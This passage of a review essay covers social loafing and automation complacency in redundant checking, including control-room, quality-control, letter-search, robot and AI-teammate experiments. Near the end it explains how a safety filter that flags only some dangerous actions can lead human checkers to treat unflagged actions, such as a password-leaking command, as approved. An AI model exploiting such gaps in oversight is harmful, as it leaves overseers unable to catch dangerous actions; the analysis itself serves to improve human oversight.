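The gap between the two groups widened during the session. People working alone made slightly more checks as time went on, perhaps because they became quicker at the tasks, while people with partners made slightly fewer. Pairs covered clearly more chambers than individuals in the first eight minutes, but this advantage almost vanished for most of the remaining time. Cymek and colleagues recommend longer sessions to find out whether the decline continues. An operator may work with the same system and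 colleague for years, so a short experiment may understate the loss in such a job.

After the session, participants rated their agreement that they had been solely responsible for the monitoring, on a scale from 1 to 4. The median was 4 for people working alone and 1.5 for people with partners. The ratings confirm that participants understood the arrangement, but they are weak evidence that reduced responsibility caused the drop, because the experimenters had told people with partners that they shared responsibility. People with partners did not report significantly lower motivation, much as Darley and Latané's students denied that other listeners had affected them.

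### Loafing or a sensible use of time

The automation in the 2016 experiment never failed. Cymek and colleagues designed it this way because most real systems fail rarely and people come to trust them. That trust affects both groups, though it may build up faster in someone who also has a partner to rely on. Because there were no failures to catch, the experiment measured only effort and does not show how many failures the pairs would have missed.

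Under a heavy workload, a participant who believes that a partner is also watching the chambers might reasonably check them less and spend more time on the arithmetic and the valves, which nobody else will do. The team as a whole might do better as a result. Better performance on those two tasks among people with partners would suggest that this happened. Cymek and colleagues recorded performance on them but did not report it, so the drop in checking could be loafing, a sensible shift of attention, or some of each.

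If each operator moves time from the shared task to individual ones, the monitoring gets worse whether they are loafing or overloaded. The reason therefore matters less to someone who added the second person to make the monitoring safer, but it matters a great deal for choosing a remedy. An operator who is loafing may respond to being held accountable, whereas one who is overloaded needs less other work, and more accountability for monitoring could make the other tasks suffer.

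### Individual feedback

Cymek's later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), added occasional automation failures, so it could measure failures found as well as checks made. It also divided the participants with partners into two groups. One group expected only a team evaluation, and the other expected individual performance feedback after the experiment.

Across two experiments, people who worked in pairs and did not expect individual feedback made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer automation failures. The combined performance of the two partners was no better than that of one person alone. If partners miss failures independently, a 25% drop in each person's catch rate cancels the benefit of a second checker only if a person working alone catches at least about 89% of the failures. If people working alone caught fewer than that, partners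 must often have missed the same failures, or the pairs had an advantage too small for the experiments to detect.

Partners who expected individual feedback made about as many checks and found about as many failures as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than individuals. Similarly, in the 2013 experiment, paired participants who knew that their individual monitoring would be tracked and reported back to them checked significantly more than those who did not, and their rise in missed failures was smaller.

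The 2018 study therefore separates the effect of having a partner from the effect of not being evaluated individually, which the 2016 study could not. Sharing the task seems to lower effort mainly when each person's contribution will not be evaluated.

This fits earlier research on loafing. Bertović describes a 1981 study by Williams, Harkins and Latané, who found that people in groups worked about as hard as they did alone when others could identify their individual output. It also fits Cheng's model, because feedback on a person's own checks gives them a reason to check regardless of what their partner does.

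However, none of the people working alone in the 2018 experiment expected feedback, so it can't rule out that feedback makes everyone check more and that this increase happened to offset the loss from having a partner. In that case, a single operator who expected feedback would also have checked more, and some loss from having a partner would remain. Testing this would require a fourth group that works alone and expects feedback. The answer may not matter much to a manager who already has two operators, but it matters to one deciding whether to pay for a second, because giving feedback to a single operator might achieve some of the same improvement for less money.

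Feedback is also harder to provide outside the laboratory. The simulation logs each reading that a participant opens, but an operator who checks a gauge by looking at it leaves no record. Feedback on the failures that operators find would be more meaningful, but real failures are so rare that most operators would go a long time without a score. Planting false failures, as airports do with fake weapons, would solve this if operators could not tell them from real ones.

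If managers count clicks instead, operators may learn to open readings without examining them, and the record would hide the poor monitoring. The experiments did not test this, and they tested only the expectation of feedback during a single session. People might check carefully while they expect a report, then become less careful if the reports never arrive or never have consequences.

### Students, strangers and real crews

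All the control room studies used similar simulations, and Manzey was an author of three of them, so their agreement is good evidence that the effect occurs in this task but weaker evidence that it occurs elsewhere. The groups were also small. The 2013 experiment divided 46 people among three conditions.

Almost all the participants in the 2016 experiment were students in their twenties who had never done the task. They received 15 euros or course credit, and a missed failure would have harmed nobody. Trained operators know how dangerous a runaway reaction can be and may face an investigation after an accident. Since people loaf less on tasks they value, the experiments probably overstate how much such operators would reduce their effort, though years of experience with reliable equipment could make them reduce it more.

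In the 2016 experiment, the partners were real people who had met each other, but the experimenters faked the shared system. They even made each participant wait for the partner to enter a network address before the practice session could start. Some earlier participants had partners who existed only in the instructions. An invented partner is useful for measuring how a belief affects effort, because the partner cannot do anything to change that belief.

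Real crew members can see and hear each other. A pilot who notices a wrong reading can tell the co-pilot, who can then check it. A crew can also agree on who watches what, to avoid repeating each other's checks. But a junior colleague may keep quiet about a doubt because the senior one seems confident. Schöbel and Manzey, whom Bertović cites, suggest that redundant human teams can fail through this kind of conformity as well as through loafing. In the Berlin control room, the wall and the ban on talking excluded both the help that partners can give each other and the pressure to agree.

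## Experiments with one person checking after another

When two people check in turn and the second sees the first's findings, the first checker should stay careful, because people loaf less when others can judge their work. The second checker will see what the first marked and may notice what they missed. But the second checker may ease off if the findings are good, because further searching will rarely turn up anything new and people loaf more when a capable partner has already done the same job. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66% of inspectors who test materials for flaws thought it unlikely that they would find something another inspector had missed.

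The first checker also has a reason to relax, since somebody else can correct any mistake. Blinding the second checker to the earlier findings weakens their reason to relax, because they cannot know that little is left to find. It also weakens the first checker's reason to be careful, because no colleague is looking at their work. Cymek therefore predicted loafing in both positions when the check is blinded, and only in the second position when it is not.

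### Transcripts and copper canisters

In the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), students checked paper transcripts that contained 12 planted errors. Some students worked alone. Others believed that another student, a faculty member, a computer, or both a faculty member and a student had checked the transcript before them or would check it afterwards. The researchers also varied whether anyone could identify a student's work.

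Students who believed their partner was reliable made more errors than students who worked alone or with a less reliable partner, according to Bertović's summary. Second checkers who followed a highly reliable person spent less time on the document and missed more errors, while those who followed a less reliable person did not. Students also loafed less when others could identify their work. Conte and Jacobs concluded that a backup checker can strengthen accountability or make it less clear, depending on that checker's status.

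Bertović studied the same question in non-destructive testing, the search for flaws inside a component without damaging it. The components were copper canisters for the permanent storage of spent nuclear fuel, and the participants were mostly trainees in the trade. They searched ultrasonic images for patches of colour that might indicate a flaw, then measured each patch. In one experiment, 29 people evaluated the same 20 images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would repeat the task after them. On average, participants missed one of the 37 patches in each condition, and they measured five wrongly when working alone and six when expecting a partner. The differences were not significant.

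Bertović's experiment is weak evidence that first checkers don't reduce their effort. People who find 36 of 37 patches have almost no room to do better alone, and Bertović did not analyse how long they took, so a small drop in effort could have gone undetected. Participants also did the same short task twice, and Bertović suggests that they may have approached it the same way both times. They sat in a room with classmates or colleagues, which may have made them more willing to work hard for an unnamed partner.

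In the other experiment, 55 people received reports that a previous inspector had supposedly filled out and checked them against the images. Some heard that this inspector had long experience of ultrasonic testing, and the rest heard nothing about the inspector. Bertović expected people to loaf more after the experienced inspector, but the description made no difference. The reports contained too many errors to support it. Bertović had meant to plant nine errors, but a later computer check found 13: three missing patches, eight wrong measurements and two false alarms. After the task, only five participants rated the inspector's performance above their own. Cymek describes this inspector as having found 66% of the flaws, but by Bertović's count the inspector found about 92%, and most of the other errors were in measurement.

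Bertović interprets the results as social compensation, because the checkers' final reports had fewer missed patches and fewer false alarms than the reports they started with. But anyone who corrects a few errors and adds none will improve a faulty report, even without trying harder than usual. Showing compensation would require a comparison group of people who did not think a partner was involved, which Bertović did not have. The number of measurement errors did not fall, possibly because measuring was hard for everyone. The experiment does show that second checkers form their own view of a partner's reliability from the partner's work, and that this view can override what they hear about the partner's experience.

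### Quality control in a simulated plant

*Sequential Human Redundancy* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022) reports two experiments on sequential checking in a simulation of chemical production. Participants did three tasks at once. One was to check the quality of chemicals, either alone or as the first or second person in a sequence.

In the blinded experiment, Cymek and Manzey found no loafing in either position. In the nonblinded experiment, second checkers, who received the quality ratings of a highly reliable partner, substantially reduced their own checking and found fewer defects, while first checkers worked about as hard as people working alone. Second checkers did not redirect this effort to the parallel task that they alone were responsible for. This suggests that they were doing less overall and had not just moved their attention to other work, a possibility that the 2016 control room experiment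 left open.

In both experiments, two people together still checked more chemicals and found more defects than one person alone. This is partly because, if only the second checker slackens, the first still catches as many errors as a lone checker would, and whatever the second catches is a gain. Suppose the first checker catches 70% of errors and the second, relying on the first, catches only 20% of those that remain. The pair catches 76%, which is more than one person would catch but far short of the 91% that two careful and independent checkers would reach, and the gain may not justify a second salary. The pair can do worse than one careful person only if the first checker also relies on the second, or if the second deletes correct findings.

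### Searching for a rare letter

A mammogram reader or baggage screener usually has a single task and marks the exact spot that looks suspicious. Cymek's two 2024 experiments imitated this work with the letter E search described earlier. Participants searched 320 images, four at a time because radiologists see four per woman. One image in ten contained a target, and the full set had 36 Es, with 92 Fs as distractors. A frame around the images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36, which set a pace of about nine seconds per image, though nobody had to stop when it changed.

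Cymek simulated the teamwork using computers that were not connected. Participants in pairs logged in together, and an icon flashed now and then as if the computers were exchanging files. Second checkers had to wait about eight minutes for the first folder of images to "arrive". Afterwards, Cymek combined the results of people in first and second position into pairs, and counted a target as found if either person had marked it.

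The blinded experiment had 60 participants: 20 working alone, 19 as first checkers and 21 as second checkers. All three groups uncovered between 87% and 90% of the image area and spent similar amounts of time. People working alone found an average of 3.58 of the nine targets in each quarter of the session, first checkers found 4.47 and second checkers 4.10. The differences were not significant, and loafing would have produced the opposite pattern. Participants in all groups said they had tried hard, and those in pairs denied that they had sometimes relied on their partner for a short rest.

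Pairs found 6.38 of nine targets, or 71%, against 40% for people working alone. Two people who each find 40% of targets, and whose misses are independent, would together find about 64%. The pairs did slightly better than that because their members individually found a little more than people working alone. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per session against 1.6, though both numbers are small for 320 images.

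Cymek chose a sample size to detect large differences between groups. The average loafing effect in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis is moderate, so the experiment could have missed a drop of that size. The frame may also have hidden a drop by giving everyone the same pace to follow. Even so, the results make it unlikely that any loss was large enough to cancel the benefit of a second checker, since the pairs would have had to fall from 6.38 targets to 3.58.

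The nonblinded experiment had 57 new participants, 19 in each group. First checkers were told that their marks would go to the second checker. Second checkers saw marks that supposedly came from their partner, but Cymek had scripted them so that every partner appeared to perform equally well. For the first three quarters of the session, the marks showed every target and no false alarms. In the last quarter the marks stopped, as if the partner had become tired, leaving nine targets unmarked.

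| Who searched | Seconds per image | Image area uncovered | Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | False alarms in the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 7.62 | 89% | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| First checker | 8.89 | 91% | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Second checker | 7.02 | 87% | 3.05 | 0.42 |
| Both combined | 16.04 | 98% | 6.06 | 4.28 |

First checkers spent significantly longer on each image than second checkers, a difference of 1.87 seconds. Neither group differed significantly from people working alone, though the difference for first checkers was close to significant (*p* = 0.07). About two-thirds of the gap between the two positions came from first checkers spending longer than people working alone. The result is therefore better evidence that the two positions differ than that second checkers reduced their effort. It is also weak evidence that people work harder when they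 know a colleague will see their marks.

Second checkers kept uncovering nearly nine-tenths of each image, although they could have saved time by only glancing at their partner's marks. For 240 images, every target they came across was already marked. They also kept a steady pace, while the other two groups sped up as the session went on. When the marks stopped, second checkers found about as many targets as people working alone. They searched a slightly larger area in the last quarter, which Cymek attributes to their noticing that their partner had begun to miss targets.

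The clearest change among second checkers was that they raised fewer false alarms than either of the other groups. Cymek suggests that they became more cautious about marking anything new. Adding a mark implies that a very reliable partner missed something, so a second checker may need to be more certain than someone marking an image with no marks yet. The same caution could lead a second checker to leave a real target unmarked, but in this experiment the number of targets found barely changed.

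Second checkers also agreed less strongly that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, with an average rating of 5.18 out of 7, compared with 6.12 for first checkers. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Cymek takes it as a sign that people in second position may knowingly choose to check faster. If so, an employer could find out why by asking them.

Together, the two checkers in the nonblinded pairs did about as well as those in the blinded pairs. In the last quarter they found 67% of the targets, compared with 70% in the blinded experiment. But no second checker saw the marks of a real first checker, who would have found fewer than half of the targets and raised some false alarms. A second checker with a partner like that might have searched harder, as people did in some earlier studies with weak partners. The program also let second checkers remove their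 partner's false alarms, so real nonblinded pairs might raise fewer than the table suggests.

The experiments also don't show that a second person is the best use of the extra time. Pairs spent about 16 seconds on each image, while a person working alone spent about eight. Cymek expects people would have found more targets under less time pressure, so one person with twice as long might have done nearly as well as two. In Cheng's model, which assumes a person searches steadily, the two arrangements give exactly the same result. A second person has an advantage if people keep missing a target they have already passed over, or if different people tend to miss different things. Testing this would require a group of people working alone with double the time.

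### Independent and collaborative checks

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to find trains heading along the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently identified misrouted trains more accurately than pairs who checked collaboratively.

Participants were also more accurate when matching one piece of information against another than when analysing and combining several. Interruptions made no measurable difference.

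The rail result agrees with the argument for blinding, but several mechanisms could have produced it. Collaborating partners may rely on each other and look less carefully. They may also look just as carefully but talk each other into the same mistake, or spend time on discussion that independent checkers spend on searching. Accuracy scores alone cannot separate these explanations. The study also compared two kinds of double check, so it does not show whether either kind beats one controller working alone.

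### A review that found no benefit

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed the evidence from outside healthcare. They searched six databases and found only nine quantitative studies, most of fair quality. Two concerned aviation, three chemical manufacturing, and four were psychological studies of proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the nine studies.

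This seems to contradict the letter search and the experiments on sequential quality control, in which pairs clearly did better. The review included neither, which partly explains the difference. It came out in January 2023, before the letter search, and none of its nine studies found an advantage for pairs, so it cannot have counted Cymek and Manzey's sequential experiments, which found one.

The aviation and chemical studies are probably the flight simulator and control room experiments described in the previous section, or similar ones. Their heavy workloads and joint evaluation made loafing more likely. Pairs in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* did better than individuals when each partner expected individual feedback, so even in this kind of task, whether a partner helped depended on how the researchers set up the work.

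Some of the control room studies also measured only one member of each pair, so they cannot show whether pairs did better than individuals. Others were small, and the results of the 2016 experiment were consistent with both no gain and the full gain that two careful people could offer. Nine studies with such limitations could all miss a real advantage. McMullan and colleagues show that industries adopted two-person checks without much evidence that they work, and call for more research on which checking processes work best. Their review does not establish that a second checker is useless in general.

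The benefit of a second checker also depends on how much one checker misses alone. The people searching for Es caught about 40% alone, so a second searcher could find many more. In Bertović's ultrasonic images, one person missed only one patch in 37, so even a perfect second inspector could have raised the catch rate by only about three percentage points. An experiment on an easy task can therefore show no benefit from a second checker even when both people work as hard as they can.

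### When the second checker slackens

The effect of a partner's reliability is clearest in the transcript study, where second checkers reduced their effort after a reliable partner but not after a poor one. The nonblinded plant experiment also used a highly reliable partner and found a large drop. Cymek's letter search used an equally reliable partner but found no significant drop compared with working alone, so a reliable partner is not enough by itself to cause one.

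Cymek thinks the most likely reason for the difference is workload. Participants in the plant simulation were switching between three tasks, and people who are short of time gain more by skipping a check that seems unnecessary. The searchers had only one task, so skipping a check would only have saved them some effort. However, people generally loaf more on easy tasks, where they feel that nobody needs their contribution, and one task is easier than three, so more loafing in the letter search was also plausible beforehand. The result favours the workload explanation, but the two sets of experiments differed in other ways too, and Cymek recommends repeating one task with and without the parallel work.

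The experiments also differed in how specific the first checker's findings were. In the plant, an alert showed that a chemical was deficient but not which measurement was wrong, so the second checker had to go through all of them to confirm it. In the letter search, a mark showed where to look. The larger drop came with the vaguer alerts, although Cymek expected precise marks to encourage loafing because a second checker can confirm the marked spots quickly and skim everything else. Precise marks evidently do not always cause a large drop, though they might among people with a heavier workload.

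A second checker who examines only what the first one flagged can remove false alarms but can't find anything the first one missed. At an airport, for example, one screener may flag a suspicious item for another to examine, and nobody looks again at the bags the first screener passed. Bertović reports that in industries such as chemicals, a supervisor typically goes to look only when an inspector has found a defect, and often checks only the report sheet. Inspectors call this the four-eyes principle.

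### Blinding as a remedy

The experiments give some support to blinding. Neither the plant simulation nor the letter search found loafing in blinded pairs, and the one large drop among second checkers came when the checker could see a reliable partner's findings. But blinded and nonblinded pairs found similar numbers of targets in the letter search, and Cymek, who did not compare them within one experiment, did not find either clearly better. The stronger argument for blinding is the worst case, in which a busy second checker receives good findings day after day and then the first checker has a bad day.

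Blinding also has drawbacks. Both people have to do the whole search, and somebody has to compare their findings and settle the disagreements. First checkers in the nonblinded letter search may have been more careful because the second checker would see their work, and blinding removes that incentive. Visible findings can also help with training. Cymek suggests placing trainee screeners second, after a colleague who is good but not perfect, so that they learn from the marks where to look and see from the occasional miss that their own search matters.

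Hiding the first checker's findings until the second has finished, and then letting the two compare results, may keep both advantages. Each would search without knowing what the other had found, but would know that the comparison will expose anything they missed. Zhao and colleagues recommend this order for nurses, and Bertović suggests involving both inspectors in the decision after an inspection, because responsibility for the outcome tends to reduce loafing. Neither Cymek's experiments nor Bertović's tested the combination, but the evidence on individual feedback in the control room gives some reason to expect it to work.

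Even when a second checker can't see the first checker's findings, other information could influence them. Bertović advises that inspectors should know nothing about their predecessor, and that an inspector called in because someone has found a critical defect should not hear about it beforehand. This is difficult in a small trade. German nuclear safety rules require the plant's owner and an authorised inspector to test the reactor's main components independently with manual ultrasound, and the two sides discuss their results only afterwards. But the two inspectors often know each other, and both are likely to know what the previous inspection found.

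## Experiments in which the other checker is a machine

A machine partner removes some reasons for loafing but not others. A robot's effort does not drop because somebody else is checking, so people have no reason to reduce their own effort in anticipation. A robot also cannot be blamed for a missed defect, which might make the person working with it feel more responsible. But it cannot form an opinion of that person's work, which removes an incentive that may have kept some first checkers careful in front of a human colleague.

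Machines also make different kinds of mistakes from people. Software that fails to recognise one hairline crack will probably fail on every similar crack, whereas a tired inspector misses cracks more haphazardly. A person who knows which kinds of crack the software misses can concentrate on those. But learning this takes experience, and people working with a reliable machine mostly see it get things right.

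Most experiments with machines give people a partner and a reason to trust it at the same time, so loafing is hard to tell apart from automation complacency.

### A robot that checks first

Cymek's group in Berlin adapted the letter search for a human-robot team. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. As in the letter search, they moved a small clear window over blurred images. Twenty-two worked alone, and the other 20 worked after a Panda industrial robot arm that had supposedly inspected each board and marked the defects in red.

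The robot's inspections were staged. Both groups watched it carry a webcam over a tray of nine boards, pausing above each one as if to take a picture, and a cable ran from the robot to the participant's computer. During the task, participants could hear the robot behind a partition, where the experimenter kept feeding it new trays. The researchers had planted the marks themselves, so they could decide when the robot would fail. No participant expressed doubt about the set-up, although all had studied human factors, the field that deals with how people use machines.

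Each quarter of the session contained 24 defects. The robot's marks were perfect in the first three quarters, but in the last quarter it missed five defects. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five, and students working alone found 4.23.

The two groups appeared to search equally hard. Both uncovered about nine-tenths of the image area, and in both the time spent on each image fell from about 19 seconds at the start to 11 by the end. They also gave similar ratings of their effort, performance and how responsible they felt.

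Despite the drop in detection, the team did much better than students working alone, who found about 80% of the defects. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and its partners found an average of 3.3 of the other five, so the team found about 98% if the partners left the correct marks in place. If the partners had searched as well as the students working alone, the team would have found 99%. The drop in detection would lower the team's result more if the machine missed more defects.

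A difference of about one defect between two small groups is also thin evidence. The researchers compared the groups with a rank test, which uses the order of the scores instead of their averages, and reported *Z* = −1.83 and *p* = 0.029. A *Z* of −1.83 gives a *p* of about 0.034 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and about 0.067 in a two-sided test. The published *p* must therefore come from a one-sided test, although the article does not say so. (The published *p* and effect size both fit a *Z* of −1.89, so one digit may be a misprint.)

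The researchers had predicted that the robot's partners would do worse and had preregistered the study, so a one-sided test is defensible. A two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the true difference between 0.1 and 1.8 defects out of five. Scores also varied much more among the robot's partners, which suggests that working with the robot affected some people a lot and others hardly at all.

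### Looking without seeing

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch conclude that people working with the robot kept moving the mouse over the images but paid less attention to what this uncovered. They cite two earlier findings. In a 2012 study by Manzey and colleagues, people using an automated assistant opened the information that would have exposed its error, missed the error, and afterwards did not know what they had looked at. In a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, most pilots scanned the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

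The same thing may have happened with the circuit boards, but the data also fit other explanations. The statistical tests of area and time cover only the first three quarters of the session, while the missed defects all come from the last quarter. Total time also does not show how people spent it. A student who lingered over each red mark to confirm it and then hurried across the rest of the board could take as long as one who searched evenly. The first student would have searched less where it mattered, and a record of how long the window rested on each part of the board could show this.

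The students may also have seen some defects and decided not to mark them, out of the same caution Cymek suspected in second checkers in the letter search. A student who noticed a faint scratch might have assumed the robot would have marked it if it counted. Data on false alarms would help to test this, but the article does not report any. The researchers suggest recording brain activity in future studies to measure mental effort. Showing participants the unmarked defects afterwards and asking whether they had noticed them would be easier but less reliable.

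Even if attention did fall, the comparison does not show why. The researchers let the solo group watch and hear the robot working on other boards, because the mere presence of a robot can change how people perform. But the robot's partners had also signed up for a study advertised as human-robot collaboration, worked under the heading "Double-Check" and saw the red marks. In the first 240 images, about an hour of work, they saw no defect that the robot had missed, while the solo group spent that hour finding defects for itself.

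By the last quarter, the robot's partners therefore had another checker to rely on, had seen it make no mistakes, had less practice at finding defects unaided and had good reason to think that unmarked defects were rare. Loafing, complacency and the low-prevalence effect would all lower their score. A third group could help to separate these causes if its members were told that the robot had already checked the boards but were never shown its marks. A drop in their score would point to loafing, because they would know about the robot without having seen it succeed.

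In Cymek's letter search, the second checkers believed their partner was human, and they found about as many unmarked targets as people working alone. Comparing this result with the robot experiment does not show that machines make people less careful than colleagues do, because the tasks differed in difficulty and the partners failed in different ways. In the letter search, the partner's marks stopped altogether, and participants seem to have noticed. The robot kept marking about four defects in five, and nothing on the screen suggested that it had started to miss any.

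### Teammates in other kinds of work

Onnasch had looked for loafing with robots in an earlier task that involved no checking. In *Social Loafing with Robots* (2020), Onnasch and Panayotidis asked people to fill gift bags with a set number and colour of cotton balls while a human or a robot did the same work. In one condition each worker's output was kept separate, and in the other both put their bags in a shared box and the experimenters evaluated them together.

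This design isolates loafing better than the circuit-board task does, because the partner was present and working in both conditions and only the sharing of the output changed. Neither the number of bags nor the number of errors differed between the conditions. Participants reported the least effort when they shared the task with the robot, as the researchers had expected, since a robot cannot judge a lazy partner. They also rated the robot's performance below the human's, and people tend to loaf less with a weak partner, so the result might have been different with a better robot. The researchers thought their performance measures might have been too coarse, or that participants had not felt much like a team.

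Siemon (2021) found the reverse pattern with an AI-based teammate. Participants' ratings of effort did not differ significantly, but their contributions in the transcripts were shorter and less detailed. They may have put in less effort, or people may just write more tersely to software. Ratings and output disagreed in these two experiments and with the circuit boards, which is a reason not to rely on either one alone.

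Some of the variation may come from differences among participants. In the experiments reported in *Idle Minds* (2025), the effect of AI on loafing depended on how strongly participants perceived the AI as present and how confident they were in their own knowledge. If both matter, an average over all participants may be a poor predictor of the effect in a particular workplace, where an expert and a trainee could react differently to the same machine.

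### Better and worse machines

If people adjust their effort to a machine's quality, they should work harder with a poor machine than with a good one. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer.

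Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, and were told in the instructions which. After four applications without AI, they tried it on eight more and learned after each one whether their own decision had been correct. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which they received no feedback. The web page recorded how long they spent and how many times they clicked to open parts of an application. For each AI, the table shows the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of that AI.

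| Recommendations | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| AI right about 75% of the time | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| AI right about 85% of the time | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| AI right almost always | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those without AI, a statistically significant difference. Recruiters with either of the better AIs spent 1.4 seconds less than those without AI, a difference well within chance. None of the differences in clicks was significant, so recruiters with the 75% AI opened about as much information as the others but took longer over it. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, describes recruiters with better AI as moving faster and delegating more. They were much faster than recruiters with the 75% AI but hardly faster than recruiters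 with no AI.

This does not quite fit the theory behind the experiment. In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, a recruiter sees the machine's signal and works out how likely the candidate is to be good. Studying the application takes effort *C*, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1, and always reveals the right answer. The recruiter studies it only if the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. With *C* at 0.1, a recruiter who is 85% sure after seeing the signal studies the application, and one who is 95% sure does not. A more accurate machine sends more decisive signals, so the recruiter studies fewer applications. A recruiter with no useful signal studies every application.

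In the model, no machine can make a recruiter work harder than having no machine, but recruiters with the 75% AI did work harder. Social compensation would explain the extra time, or recruiters may have needed longer to weigh advice that they could neither follow blindly nor ignore. The extra time shrank from about 12 seconds in the first half of the main task to about 8 in the second, so some of it may have gone into learning how to use the advice.

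It is also unclear what the recruiters were responding to. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some" mistakes. He suspects that the percentages themselves had no effect. He doubts that the results on decision accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about those on time and effort.

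The comparison between the 75% and 85% AIs does not test for loafing, because both groups had a machine and only its quality and description differed. Recruiters also made the final decisions themselves and earned an individual bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, so the usual conditions for loafing were missing. The comparison does show that people spend less time checking when they believe the machine is better, which may be complacency or a sensible way to save time.

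In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) proposed that such trust builds up as an AI repeatedly makes correct decisions, leading people to follow it without thinking. They tested 239 people on decisions in a criminal justice setting. Participants in whom the researchers had induced this habit did poorly when the AI was wrong, while those who saw only an explanation of its decisions were better at overriding its mistakes. The researchers call the habit "algorithmic loafing", but it is closer to automation complacency, because it develops from the AI's record of correct decisions and would not require a shared task.

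### What a missing warning seems to mean

A machine that marks some items also changes how people see the items it leaves unmarked. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed that putting warnings on some false news headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Readers took a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline.

In their first study, 5,271 people rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no warnings, and the others saw six of the false headlines marked as disputed by fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of marked headlines by 0.032 and raised that of unmarked headlines, both true and false, by 0.011. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people did not notice or understand the warning.

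In the second study, the researchers stamped the word "FALSE" across the picture and told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. The 1,568 participants said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them false.

| What participants saw | Would consider sharing a stamped false headline | Would consider sharing an unstamped false headline |
|---|---|---|
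| No stamps | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| The same, plus "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Trusting the unstamped headlines more was reasonable on average. When only false headlines carried stamps, four of the 20 unstamped headlines (20%) were false, compared with 50% of the full set. But the same inference made people more willing to share those four. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38% of participants thought unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, even though the instructions had said that an unstamped headline might not have been checked.

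In the second study, a warning stamp cut willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and the lack of a stamp raised it by 6.4. On these figures, stamping reduces the sharing of false headlines overall only if it reaches more than about 32% of them (6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4) = 0.32). Pennycook and colleagues also put the threshold at about a third, and add that the effect might be smaller where people know that most headlines go unchecked.

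Other researchers have not always found the effect. In *Real solutions for fake news?*, Clayton and colleagues (2019) found that tagging some headlines did not change how accurate participants thought the untagged ones were. An effect as small as the one in Pennycook and colleagues' first study would be easy to miss. The larger effect in their second study appeared when the stamps were conspicuous and participants had heard that most headlines had been checked.

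A safety filter that flags only some dangerous actions could mislead a human checker in the same way. Suppose one action in ten is dangerous and the filter flags three-quarters of the dangerous ones and nothing else. About 2.7% of the unflagged actions are then dangerous, but a person who takes a missing flag as approval will treat them all as safe. Filters also tend to target particular kinds of danger. Pennycook and colleagues worry that warnings on fabricated stories make stories that are merely slanted seem more trustworthy, and a filter built to catch file deletions might likewise make a command that leaks a password look safe.

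The "TRUE" stamps removed the effect in the second study because they made it clear that unstamped headlines had not been checked. A filter could similarly show which actions it had examined and which were outside its scope. That would help with the unexamined actions, but any action the filter wrongly passed would now carry a mark of approval. The experiment could not reveal this problem because all the stamps were correct.

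Pennycook and colleagues measured belief and willingness to share, and their participants were not responsible for catching anything. Less suspicion should lead to less checking, as in Lijo's model, but only an experiment that records how closely people inspect unflagged items could confirm this.

### Feeling responsible beside a machine

If a machine partner weakens people's sense of responsibility, it could lower their effort, as other listeners did in the bystander experiments. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, measured responsibility directly. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. In each emergency the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose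 from, depending on the group. The correct action was available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

Participants then rated how responsible they had been for the crash. Those with a single available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ from one another. People with one action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less. Having the AI remove options did not reduce felt responsibility as long as some choice remained. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because this could not save the drone.

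It is less clear whether people shifted the blame to the machine. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups, but the results section gives a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

The group with six actions is a fair control, because it did the same task with the same screen and the AI removed none of the actions. But the experiment measured people's feelings after a crash, not how carefully they had watched the drone, so it cannot show loafing. The group with one action also had little reason to study the situation, since the AI had already made the decision. Its members chose faster and more accurately than the others. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight makes sense in such an arrangement.

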